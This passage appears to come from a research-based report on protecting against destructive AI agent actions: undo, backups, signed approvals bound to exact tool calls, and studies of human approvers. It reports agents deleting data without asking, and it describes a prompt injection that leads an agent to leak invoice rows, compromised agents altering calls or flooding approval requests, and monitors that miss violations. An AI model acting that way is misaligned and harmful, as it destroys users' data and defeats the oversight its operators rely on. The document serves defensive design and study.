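If an agent must be able to delete data, the storage system can keep that data recoverable for a while. Soft deletion hides a file or record but keeps its contents for a set period, like the recycle bin on a personal computer. With delayed deletion, the system carries out the request only after a wait, which is 48 hours at Railway.

A delay resembles a confirmation gate, except that the deletion goes ahead unless somebody objects. The owner therefore has to learn about the request in time, through a channel they read. Forty-eight hours would have been enough at PocketOS, where the loss was obvious by the next morning, but it might be too short for records that a program reads only at the end of the month.

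Neither method protects the data if the agent can end the waiting period. Permission to delete must be separate from permission to erase permanently, and the agent should have only the first. Backups need the same separation. At PocketOS, a backup would have survived if it had been in another account, where the agent's credentials could not alter or delete it. A live copy that repeats every change within seconds cannot replace a backup, because it also repeats the deletion.

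These protections have drawbacks. Retained data takes up storage, and keeping it may conflict with a company's legal duty to erase personal data when a customer asks. Delaying a deletion can also do harm when a leaked password needs to be removed quickly. But these drawbacks are mostly predictable, and unlike a confirmation prompt, a backup doesn't become less effective with repeated use.

### Undo as part of the agent's software

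Patil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that undo should cover an agent's actions generally. Their software would let an agent act first and let the user reverse the outcome afterwards. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code that will produce it, but conceded that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

How it reverses an action depends on where the action took place:

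- For a call to an outside service, the software looks for a matching reverse call. A developer can supply the pair in advance, or the model can suggest one, which carries no guarantee. Knowing that "delete message" reverses "send message" is not enough, because the reverse call must also identify the right messages.
- For a database, it can hold the changes in a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes permanent only when the user commits them. This gives a reliable way back but can make other users wait. A reverse operation written by the model avoids the wait but may not restore everything.
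- For files, it uses Git, a system that records successive versions of a project. Git covers only the folder it tracks, so the software also confines the agent to that folder.

Patil and colleagues describe a design but report no trial with users. An experiment in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about when an undo should happen. This team, which is not the one that built the predictor, tested a system called Caper. It saves the state of an isolated workspace, runs the agent's command there with the network switched off, and records what changed. A separate model compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the new state; otherwise it restores the saved one and tells the agent why.

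In one task, the user asked for a database migration, but the command would also have deleted three tables. The command's text did not show this, but the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes in the trial run. Caper restored the workspace, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command concealed a harmful change to files. Without an approval step, 72% of the tasks ended in harm. With Caper, 7.8% did, and Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the command was safe. With YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes after each command and leaves it to reverse them, 35% did. The agent reversed something in 66 tasks, and the harm remained in 33 of the other 36. An undo function therefore helps only if someone recognises that it is needed, and the agent that made the mistake is poorly suited to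 doing that.

With Claude Code's auto mode, 63% of the same tasks ended in harm, but the researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the figure does not measure the product Anthropic ships. The experiment also did not include attackers who adapt to Caper. A program might behave well in the trial run and do damage later, in which case Caper would have approved it on accurate but incomplete evidence.

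### Where undo fails

Undo can restore only what the operator still controls. Caper switches off the network during the trial run because restoring a workspace cannot undo a password leak. The owner can replace the password, but whoever received it may have already used it. On a separate set of 682 tasks, which included such leaks, harm occurred slightly more often with YoloFS (21.2%) than with no approval step (19.7%). The difference is small enough to be chance, but the results don't show that later reversal helped.

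Later events can also make a reversal harmful, because people and programs build more work on an error the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose an agent corrupts a shop's price list on Monday and someone notices on Thursday. Restoring a backup from just before the error would bring back the correct prices but erase three days of orders. To keep those orders, the shop would have to correct the prices separately and decide what to do about customers who paid the wrong amount.

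Undo can restore an email that an agent deleted, if the software kept a copy, but it cannot make a recipient forget a customer's diagnosis or a confidential offer that the agent sent. For actions like this, Patil and colleagues, like OWASP, resort to letting the agent read email but not send it. An agent whose job is to send email cannot work under that restriction, so the decision to send has to be right before the message goes out.

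## The case for approvals tied to the exact action and given outside the agent's reach

Asking a person before an agent sends a message that can't be recalled helps only if the answer comes from that person and concerns that message. Kodathala and colleagues turn this into a two-part test. Someone who has taken over the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be bound to the exact action that runs.

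Many familiar forms of approval are either within the agent's reach or not tied to an exact action. A "yes" typed into the agent's chat is within its reach, because whoever controls the agent may also be able to write in that chat. If a one-time code sent to the user's phone does not specify an action, an agent that receives the code for one call could use it for another. Approval of a whole session has the same weakness.

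If a compromised agent can answer for the approver or change a call after the approver answers, the chance *r* that the approver stops that agent's harmful calls effectively falls to zero, however carefully the approver reads.

### A rule borrowed from payments

Banks faced both problems first. A password and a one-time code protect an account better than a password alone, but a customer who types both into a fake bank page gives both away. The added protection comes from keeping the two where one attacker cannot reach both. So a passkey stored on the computer where the agent runs gives no independent protection against that agent, although it might keep out a stranger who has stolen a password.

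European payment law added a requirement to tie approval to a particular transaction. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, as Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the authentication code for a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both while authenticating, and changing either invalidates the code. If someone approves a €40 payment to a bookshop, the code can't be used to pay the bookshop €4,000 or to pay €40 to anyone else.

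*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets agents use passwords and keys without holding them. The paper calls payment checks of this kind the closest precedent for approving an agent's actions, but notes that a bank's customer deals directly with a trusted app, whereas an agent stands between its user and the action.

Tool calls also vary more than payments. The law can specify the two details that matter most in a payment, but an email has recipients, blind copies, attachments and body text, and any of them could cause harm. Kodathala and colleagues therefore want the approval to cover every argument of the call.

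### The seven properties

They divide their test into seven properties, which apply to the bucket `reports-archive` as follows:

- Independence from the agent means that nothing the agent controls is enough to read, forge, answer or reuse an approval. This includes its memory, its tools, the chat, the machine it runs on and any credential stored there.
- Binding ties the approval to that deletion and no other.
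- Single use means that the approval expires, and that it causes at most one deletion before then.
- Trusted rendering requires, besides a card built by code outside the agent's influence, that two different actions never produce the same card. The agent's own explanation may appear only in an area marked as untrusted.
- A verifiable record lets an outsider who has only the person's public key check that the person's device signed this action.
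- Limits on standing approvals restrict them to later actions that match every detail the person approved, except details the person explicitly left open within a bound. The number of uses and the period are also fixed.
- Resistance to floods means that the agent cannot obtain a "yes" by asking again and again.

Binding an approval to the exact action matters more than keeping a verifiable record of it, because an unbound approval can release an action that nobody approved. If only the record is missing, the approval can still stop a forged deletion, though it will be harder to prove afterwards who allowed a genuine one.

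All seven also depend on the agent having no other way to act. *Faramesh* (2026) therefore calls for a boundary between an agent's reasoning and its actions that the agent cannot bypass, and for every action to reach that boundary in a standard form.

### Deleting one bucket, step by step

Suppose the agent again wants to delete `reports-archive`, and that `delete_bucket` now removes the files and then the bucket, so one approval covers the whole loss. The agent has no cloud credential, so it must send the call to a gateway, a program on another machine that holds the credential and serves as the enforcement point. The steps below follow ASU, a gateway Kodathala and colleagues built to test their ideas, with some fields left out.

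The gateway first writes the call in a standard form:

`{"args":{"bucket":"reports-archive"},"session":"s-71","tool":"delete_bucket","user":"dana"}`

The standard form fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the number format. Without it, two programs could describe the same deletion in slightly different text and get different digests. According to UCP, a protocol for online commerce, this matters more for approvals than for ordinary requests. A server checks an ordinary request immediately, over the connection it arrived on, but an approval may pass through several systems and may need to be checked months later.

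Yu and colleagues warn of a more dangerous error, in which two different actions produce the same text. An approval for one would then release the other, however strong the digest. ASU makes such errors less likely by having the developer declare each tool's arguments and their types, and by rejecting any call that contains an undeclared argument.

Next, the gateway computes the digest

*h* = H(action)

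where H is the hash function SHA-256 and the action is the text above. Say that *h* begins with `7c41` (the digests in this example are invented). The gateway's policy requires approval for deletions, so it stores the call and gives the agent only an approval identifier, `a-309`. The agent receives neither the card nor anything it could use to answer.

Dana, who is responsible for the storage, opens the approval page on her phone. The page comes straight from the gateway and shows a card built from the stored call. For her signature, the gateway computes a challenge

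*c* = H(*h*, *id*, *n*, *g*)

Here *id* is the approval identifier and *n* is a random value that the gateway uses only once. *g* is the digest of any standing approval granted at the same time, and is empty here because Dana isn't granting one. The full formula also contains a fixed label that marks the challenge as an approval. The gateway names each field before it computes the digest because, if it just joined the values, `a-309` followed by `7c41` would give the same text as `a-30` followed by `97c41`.

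Dana puts her finger on the sensor, and the phone signs *c* together with the web address of the page. The gateway checks the signature with her public key. It also checks that the address is its own and that she unlocked the passkey for this signature. It then marks the request as approved and keeps the signature as a receipt.

When the agent returns with `a-309`, the gateway changes the status from approved to used in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous attempts cannot both succeed. It then runs the call it stored earlier. If the agent sends only the identifier, it can trigger only the deletion Dana saw.

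Suppose an attacker controls the agent and has it send the same identifier with the bucket name changed to `reports-active`. The gateway writes the new call in the standard form and computes its digest, which begins with `e09b`. This does not match `7c41`, so the gateway refuses the call. The attacker cannot reuse Dana's signature for the new call, because it covers a challenge computed from the old digest and the new digest would give a different challenge.

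If the approval is marked as used before the deletion and the connection to the storage service fails at that moment, the files may survive and Dana will have to approve again. This order is still better for a deletion, because approving again takes only a minute, whereas a repeated deletion could destroy files that someone has put there since.

ASU can also leave the final check to the service that carries out the action. The gateway issues a short-lived token containing *h*, the intended service and an expiry time, and the service accepts the token only once. A host such as Railway could then confirm for itself that a person had approved the deletion of a particular volume, but only if it had built support for these tokens.

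### When the bucket changes and the call does not

A matching digest shows that the call is the one Dana approved, but it doesn't show whether the bucket's contents have changed since she looked. The bucket may have held old reports then and another team's accounts ten minutes later.

Lecture slides from UT Austin address this gap. In their example, the approval expires after 15 minutes, the digest must match and the one-time value works only once, much as in ASU. Just before acting, the program must also confirm that the facts the reviewer relied on still hold. For an online quiz, these include that it is unpublished and that nobody has attempted it. If any of them has changed, the program must stop and prepare a new request. For the bucket, the gateway would record the number of files and the time of the last change when it builds the card, and check that both are the same before it releases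 the call. A file could still arrive between this check and the deletion, but that interval would last moments rather than minutes.

### What the record can prove

Dana's signature shows that her phone signed the approval for this deletion, but not that she saw an accurate card. A passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, and the page supplies the text she reads. Kodathala and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the key. An outsider can conclude that Dana agreed to the deletion only if they also trust the page.

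*OASNT* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, would narrow this gap. Its signed token contains one digest of the action and another of the text that the person read, so an investigator with copies of both the action and the text could check whether the text described the action. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another draft, aims to produce a record that people can check without relying on the company that runs the agent. The IETF has not endorsed either draft.

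TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design note from a small project for a web publishing system, describes a fault that could let an approved destructive call run without even an ordinary log entry of who approved it. When the software failed to record the approval, it treated the failure as a warning and carried on. The remedy is to block the call if the software cannot store the approval.

### Who signs, what they sign and who acts

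Others had proposed digests and separate devices for approving agents' actions before Kodathala and colleagues, who claim neither idea as their own. Four designs combine these ideas in different ways. SUDP comes from Yu and colleagues. ADR 0030 is a design decision in Microsoft's toolkit for enforcing policies on agents' tool calls. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is Google's specification for purchases by agents. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), usually known as CIBA, defines a way to approve a login or payment on a second device. CIBA predates today's agents, and developers combine it with RFC 9396, a standard for describing in detail what an access token should permit.

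| Design | Who signs | What the approval covers | Who carries out the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUDP | The user's device | A digest of the operation and a one-time value | A custodian that keeps the credential |
| ADR 0030 | Nobody; the software records a decision | A digest of the whole action | The application that contains the toolkit |
| AP2, user present | Normally the user, on a trusted screen | One exact checkout and its payment | The merchant and the payment companies |
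| CIBA with RFC 9396 | Nobody signs the action; an identity provider issues a token | The details that the requesting program supplied | Whichever program receives the token |

SUDP addresses the risk of giving agents reusable credentials, as most do now. An attacker who takes over such an agent for a minute may steal a credential that works for months. Yu and colleagues cite an audit that found that 520 of 17,022 published skills (add-ons for agents) leaked credentials. In their protocol, the agent can only propose an operation. The proposal states the type of action, its target and limits, who may carry it out, when the permission expires and how many times it can be used.

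The user's fingerprint then produces a signature on the operation and releases a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the credential. A thief who copied the custodian's disk would have only encrypted data, and the custodian could not act without the user. However, the credential is readable in the custodian's memory during an operation, and Yu and colleagues rely on special hardware to protect it there.

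If Crane had moved the token into SUDP's custodian and deleted the copy in the file, the agent at PocketOS would have found no usable token. The protocol cannot protect a credential stored elsewhere. It also does not guarantee that a human makes the decision, because Yu and colleagues allow another agent to take the user's role.

ADR 0030 is simpler. Kodathala and colleagues report that it ties each approval to a digest of the whole action, lets each approval be used only once, refuses the action if any check fails, and keeps a log that makes later changes detectable. It does not accept a model's output as human approval. Kodathala and colleagues also found that the toolkit writes some decimal numbers differently from the standard form, so a checker written in another programming language could reject a valid approval. This is inconvenient, but it does not allow a wrong action to run.

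ADR 0030 leaves the more important decisions to the application's developer: where the person answers, who builds the card and how many requests may wait at once. A developer could follow it and still show the request in a window that the agent controls. The design ties each approval to an exact action and lets it be used only once, but the developer has to keep the answer out of the agent's reach and make sure trusted code displays the request.

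In AP2, the merchant first signs a checkout that sets out the purchase. The shopping agent then prepares two permissions, called mandates, one for the checkout and one for its payment. Both contain the digest of the signed checkout. The user sees and signs them on a "trusted surface", which must run on fixed code with no language model involved. The merchant then compares the digest with the checkout it issued, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment mandate. If the agent alters the purchase after the user signs, the merchant's check fails.

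AP2 is therefore strong where several companies check the same purchase. But it allows one company to take several or all of the roles, and it lets the checking companies rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own key. In that case the approval is independent only if the provider keeps its signing system out of the agent's reach. AP2 also doesn't apply directly to deletions, because a storage company would first have to agree to check mandates, whereas a merchant already has its own reasons to check an order.

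CIBA ties the approval to the action most weakly. A program, called the client, asks an identity provider to contact the user, who answers on a phone. One example from Fernandez and colleagues is a bank teller who needs to identify a customer. The client may add a short message, shown on both devices, so the user can tell they belong together. After the user approves, the client receives a token and uses it to act.

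If the agent is the client, it can write the message and will hold the token. RFC 9396 lets the request describe the action precisely, but Kodathala and colleagues note that the requesting side still supplies this description and the user does not sign it. Yu and colleagues also object that the requester ends up with the token and may be able to use it again.

Both problems shrink if a gateway outside the agent's reach acts as the client. It could write the description from the call it holds, keep the token and carry out the call itself. An organisation that already uses CIBA could get most of the seven properties this way, but not a record signed by the user.

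### How a standing approval can stay narrow

A standing approval releases actions that nobody has seen, so for binding to hold, the person must sign the limits on those actions. In ASU the gateway, not the agent, writes the standing approval from the call on the card, and the approval's digest is the value *g* in the challenge. Dana's signature therefore covers both the present action and the limits on later ones.

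Under a standing approval, only amounts and free text may vary, amounts up to a cap and text up to a set length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses stay fixed. If Dana approves a payment of €150 to a hosting company and allows similar ones, the agent can later pay that company €140 with a different note, but it cannot pay anyone else. The standing approval applies to one tool in one session and has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total.

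ASU also keeps a running total across approvals, because an agent could otherwise split one large action into many small ones. By default, after five actions (not counting reads) or $200 within ten minutes, the gateway requires the user to confirm again, even if a standing approval would otherwise cover the action.

Under these rules a standing approval is almost useless for deletions. A bucket's name is neither an amount nor free text, so the approval must specify it, and an agent that deletes forty unused buckets would need forty approvals. That many requests would bring back approval fatigue. As a compromise, SUDP lets the user sign one list of exact operations, such as forty deletions, each naming its bucket. Claude Code users rejected whole plans far more often than single requests, but a list of forty similar names is harder to judge than a plan, and the user could easily miss one wrong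 name.

SUDP's own standing approvals are broader because the user can allow any number of uses until an expiry time. Yu and colleagues intend them for repeated tasks that the user considers low-risk, such as reading an inbox. The custodian appears to need the decryption key until the approval ends, so part of the protection against theft is missing during that time.

For purchases made while the user is away, AP2 lets the user sign limits instead of an exact checkout. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key. The limits specify that key, so another program cannot use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still allows the task. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase is within the limits.

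To prevent two purchases under one permission, AP2 forbids the agent to present the permission again unless the earlier attempt was rejected, but a compromised agent may ignore this rule. It may also ignore a spending limit if nobody outside the agent adds up the payments, and Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's sample code leaves this addition to the developer. If a merchant or payment company stored the running total itself, the agent could not change it.

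### Limiting the number of requests

Even if an agent cannot forge an approval, it can keep asking for one. ASU allows at most one pending request per session and three per user, and treats identical requests as one. It also accepts at most six calls a minute per session and locks the agent out after three refusals.

CIBA, specified by Fernandez and colleagues, can also require a secret code from the user before the provider sends any request to the phone. This works at a bank counter, where the customer is present to enter the code. An agent that works overnight would have to store the code, so anyone who took over the agent would have it too.

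Such limits can also interrupt legitimate work. An agent may be refused three times only because it kept choosing the wrong files, and the user must then unlock it before the task can continue. For deletions the interruption is probably worth it, since an agent refused three times misunderstands either the task or its permissions.

### A harmful action, truthfully shown

Kodathala and colleagues state the main limit of their view, which is that a person can still approve a harmful action that the card describes truthfully. Suppose Dana's card correctly shows the bucket name `reports-archive`, the number of files and the fact that no program has read them for a year, but a colleague has promised those files to an auditor. Dana approves, the signature is valid, the digest matches and the gateway deletes the bucket. The files are lost even though all seven properties held, and the record proves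 only that Dana made the mistake.

The approval also covers the call, and the call's effects may be hard to tell from it. The developer who lost 48,218 live files could have signed a digest of the agent's deletion script on his phone, and the gateway would have run that exact script, including the error. To show him the effects, the gateway would have had to work out beforehand which files the script would delete. ASU works out where a path in the call leads, following links if the gateway's own machine carries out the action, and it flags commands that have a program embedded in them. Neither measure predicts everything a script will do.

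A signed approval also offers no protection against an action that the policy allows without confirmation. An organisation that adopts the design therefore still needs narrow credentials and backups, just as it would if it asked for confirmation only rarely. It must also declare the arguments of every tool and move its credentials to a separate gateway, which is a lot of work for a small company.

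Whether the work is worthwhile depends on the threat. None of the losses at Replit, PocketOS or in the test folder is known to have involved a forged approval or a call that changed after approval. In the first two, the agent acted without asking, and a simple gate with an accurate card might have been enough to prevent the loss. Trusted rendering is the most useful of the seven properties against mistakes like the one at PocketOS, because an agent that writes its own card repeats its mistake in what the person reads.

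Approvals tied to the exact action and given outside the agent's reach matter most when an attacker controls the agent. A company whose agent reads email from strangers and can delete customer records has reason to want both safeguards. For an agent that tidies one developer's scratch files, a backup would take less work and would also cover deletions the developer wrongly approves.

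## Whether people refuse the requests they should refuse

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. That figure alone does not show whether they refuse the requests they should.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and the user would refuse 5 of them if they knew all the consequences. A perfect reviewer refuses those 5 and accepts the rest, an acceptance rate of 99.5%. Someone who approves everything without reading it has an acceptance rate of 100%. The two rates differ by only half a percentage point, even though the second reviewer misses all 5 requests that should be refused.

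If 5 of 1,000 requests are bad, a user who accepts 93% of the requests refuses 70, and at least 65 of those are harmless. The user may have refused the harmless ones because they preferred another approach or did not understand the command. The 70 refusals might include all 5 bad requests or none of them. A 93% acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that the user accepted any bad requests, unless more than 7% of all requests were bad.

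The useful figure is the share of bad requests that people refuse, the *r* in the earlier calculation. To measure it, researchers have to know which requests are bad, usually because they planted them. They also need to measure the share of harmless requests that people refuse, because someone who refuses everything stops every bad request but gets no work done.

Asking people how carefully they review requests doesn't show whether they refuse the ones they should. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully. In another survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of past incidents with agents were no more careful about approvals.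 The result was similar after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions unread.

### A permitted step that completes a forbidden workflow

Even an attentive approver can miss a bad request if nothing in it looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send that file to the auditor.

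The agent is allowed to send files, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file's name looks ordinary. But sending the file would give the auditor the rows the user wanted to withhold. The approver could notice this only by connecting the attachment to the earlier copying step and to the restriction in the original request.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the tool call itself, so a card that displays the recipient prominently helps there but not in the invoice case. A signed approval wouldn't help either, because the agent sends exactly the file the user approved. An overeager agent could cause the same leak without an attacker, for instance by adding the raw rows because it predicted that the auditor would want them.

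If the confirmation card shows only the final call, the approver has no good reason to refuse, and more attention would not help, because the card leaves out the history of the file.

### Four approval cards and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested how much that history helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval cards. After two practice rounds, each person decided on 12 requests from an agent, six harmless and six bad, for 960 decisions in total. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. They included both local and cumulative violations, and some workflows had 12 steps.

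The simplest card gave a short description of the action, like a conventional prompt. The second added the call's exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of events in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and showed their combined effect. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It did not label the action a violation, so the approver still had to compare the action with the restriction.

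| Approval card | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with combined consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

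A card that makes people warier of every request would also reduce approvals of bad ones. General wariness probably explains only a small part of the result, since refusals of bad requests rose by about 31 percentage points between the first card and the last, while refusals of harmless requests rose by about 6.

Most of the improvement came from showing people the full log instead of the short description, which lowered the share of bad requests approved by 22.5 points. The share fell by another 8.3 points when the card also summarised the consequences. After adjusting for the type of task, the length of the workflow and other differences, the researchers estimated that the summary reduced the share by 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under their model, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The summary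 may therefore have helped a great deal or not at all. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

The summary seemed most useful in the 12-step workflows, where people approved 13 of 60 bad requests with the summary and 20 of 60 with the log. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either card. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a small diagram might work better.

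Better review also took more effort. The median decision took about twice as long with the fourth card as with the first, and people's scores on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 43.0. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests with 5 bad ones, people would approve about 2.8 of the bad requests with the first card and about 1.2 with the fourth. With the fourth card, they would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests, and reading would take about 9.2 hours instead of 4.5 if every decision took the median time.

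At the error rates for the short description, people would accept about 91.5% of those 1,000 requests, close to Anthropic's 93%, but would still refuse 45% of the bad ones. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only 13.6% of the bad requests.

One likely reason for the gap is that half the requests in the Hossain study were bad, whereas Anthropic planted a single dangerous command in each tester's session. People who see a bad request every minute learn to expect them. The studies also used different tasks and participants, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from how often bad requests appeared. Bad requests are rare in ordinary use, so the percentages in the table are probably too optimistic for an approver who sees one a month.

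### Producing the summary without a person

The volunteers always saw a correct summary. In real use, software would have to work out the consequences, and the approver would not see any that it missed. Hossain and colleagues therefore built a monitor that records the agent's calls and their effects and ignores the agent's description of its work. When the agent writes a file, the monitor marks it as derived from everything that went into it, even if only some of that material was copied. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the expected effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The "unknown" result prevents missing evidence from being treated as proof of safety.

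In a test on 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When the researchers hid the earlier steps from it, it found 20% of the cumulative violations, compared with 86% normally. When they withheld the user's restriction, it found 37.5% and raised more false alarms, so general caution about sensitive data is a poor substitute for knowing what the user prohibited.

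The researchers also had the monitor block both violations and unknown cases, with no human involved. The number of runs in which an unauthorised action took effect fell from 52 of 120 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

These results depend on a complete record. When the monitor saw only part of what the agent did, it found 64% of cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. A company whose agents work through several outside services might often have only a partial record. Both agents in the test ran on small open models, and the attacks were scripted.

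Hossain and colleagues propose that the monitor block clear violations and a person decide the unknown cases, using a card that states what evidence is missing. People would then get fewer requests, and only those where they can add something. They would also depend on the monitor, and a confident but wrong summary could mislead them more than a plain log would. For this reason, each statement on the card links to the events behind it. The researchers have not yet tested whether people would catch a wrong summary.

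*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, also recommends looking beyond single actions and organising oversight around the user's "mandate", meaning their expectations about how the agent will do the task. The invoice card applies part of this idea by repeating the user's restriction next to the request.

### People who are busy with something else

The volunteers in the card study only had to review. Most people who supervise an agent are also trying to finish something else, and they seem to notice much less.

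In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did ordinary work, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with help from agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Each person saw one of three warnings. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% of people later reported that something had seemed unusual or that they were unsure. With a reminder beside every answer, 20% did. The third warning interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious, and even then, only 25% reported anything like this.

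The interruption helped most when people could easily check the result. In a web search task, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the interruption. In a travel task that required a detailed comparison, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. An approval card that stops the work but leaves the approver to investigate may therefore do little to help them notice a problem.

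Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. Approval requests could reassure people in the same way, although the study did not test this.

The comparison between the warnings is uncertain because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people in its method but groups of 183, 60 and 60 in its results. Every task contained an attack, so the study cannot show how often the warnings would have made people suspicious of honest work. Above all, the study measured what people noticed, not what they refused. Someone who overlooked a manipulated ranking of candidates might still refuse a clear request to delete a mailbox.

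In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to write short functions with a coding agent, and measured whether they corrected the agent's mistakes. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, but they corrected 28 of 71 such errors (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. When a check visibly failed, they readily found the problem.

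An approver's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have understood a request. Time spent was more informative, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. People who had spotted a problem probably spent the extra time fixing it, so the difference doesn't show that a forced delay would help.

Relevant skill seems to help. Advanced programmers corrected 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, though the groups were small. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other people (6.8% against 9.6% with the opening notice), but the difference could be due to chance. Knowing Python helps someone find an error in Python code, but it does not necessarily make them doubt an agent that has worked well so far.

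### What supervision improves

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found more encouraging results. The researchers tested 16 manipulative website designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and information hidden in long terms, and compared people who used the sites themselves with people who watched an agent and could step in. They report that supervision helped with 14 of the designs, but their figures show an improvement in 10. In four others, everyone in both groups avoided the manipulation, and in the remaining two, supervised agents did worse. The gain was largest for preselected settings, which 33% of people avoided on their own and 80% avoided when supervising an agent.

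People often succeeded because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, even if they had not recognised the manipulation. This habit is also useful for destructive actions, because someone who sees an unexpected deletion can refuse it first and find out later what went wrong. Participants also almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. But a purchase is an easy case, because most people know what an order should look like and have a reason to care about the price.

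Supervision also narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent had chosen. One participant said of a product the agent had picked, "I did not even see other ones." When supervising, 66% of people reported noticing no manipulation, compared with 59% when working alone. An approval card can similarly narrow attention, because a card for approving a bucket's deletion does not prompt anyone to consider whether the agent could archive it instead.

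Making an agent's work easier to inspect does not necessarily help people judge it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge a web-browsing agent's finished answers, and half of the answers were wrong. For some answers, the employees saw the usual record of the agent's steps. For the others, they saw a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the evidence.

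With the new display, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%. The published figures imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so accuracy rose only because they rejected fewer correct ones. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

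The new display may have caused some of that false confidence. It put a tick next to each requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was wrong. A tick on an approval card is useful only if it comes from an independent check. Several people had also justified wrong decisions earlier in the study by pointing out that the agent's approach was reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still try to delete the wrong bucket.

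Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied work that the agent had already finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people also need to supervise agents during the work, because checking only the output misses errors and some actions are irreversible. But moving the review earlier does not by itself make people better at it. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several strategies. According to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well users corrected them. This gives some support to measures that keep bad actions from reaching the approver.

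### Falling attention and sensible skipping

People ignored security prompts long before there were AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite three earlier studies. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tended to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembled ones they already knew. A large 2013 study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt showed that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design, so a bad result for one prompt does not mean that every prompt will fail.

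Part of the explanation is habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly. *Let the Agent Do It?* also links habituation to agents' permission requests, and one practitioner interviewed for it said there was "no way" to go through them all.

Approving a request without reading it can be sensible. Suppose a command that tidies the layout of some code has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $50 of damage. Reading the request would save at most a twentieth of a cent on average, which is worth less than a second of most people's time, so even an alert user would approve it at once. If the same user approves a deletion a minute later because it looks like the last forty layout commands, their attention has failed. An approval log records both decisions as quick approvals.

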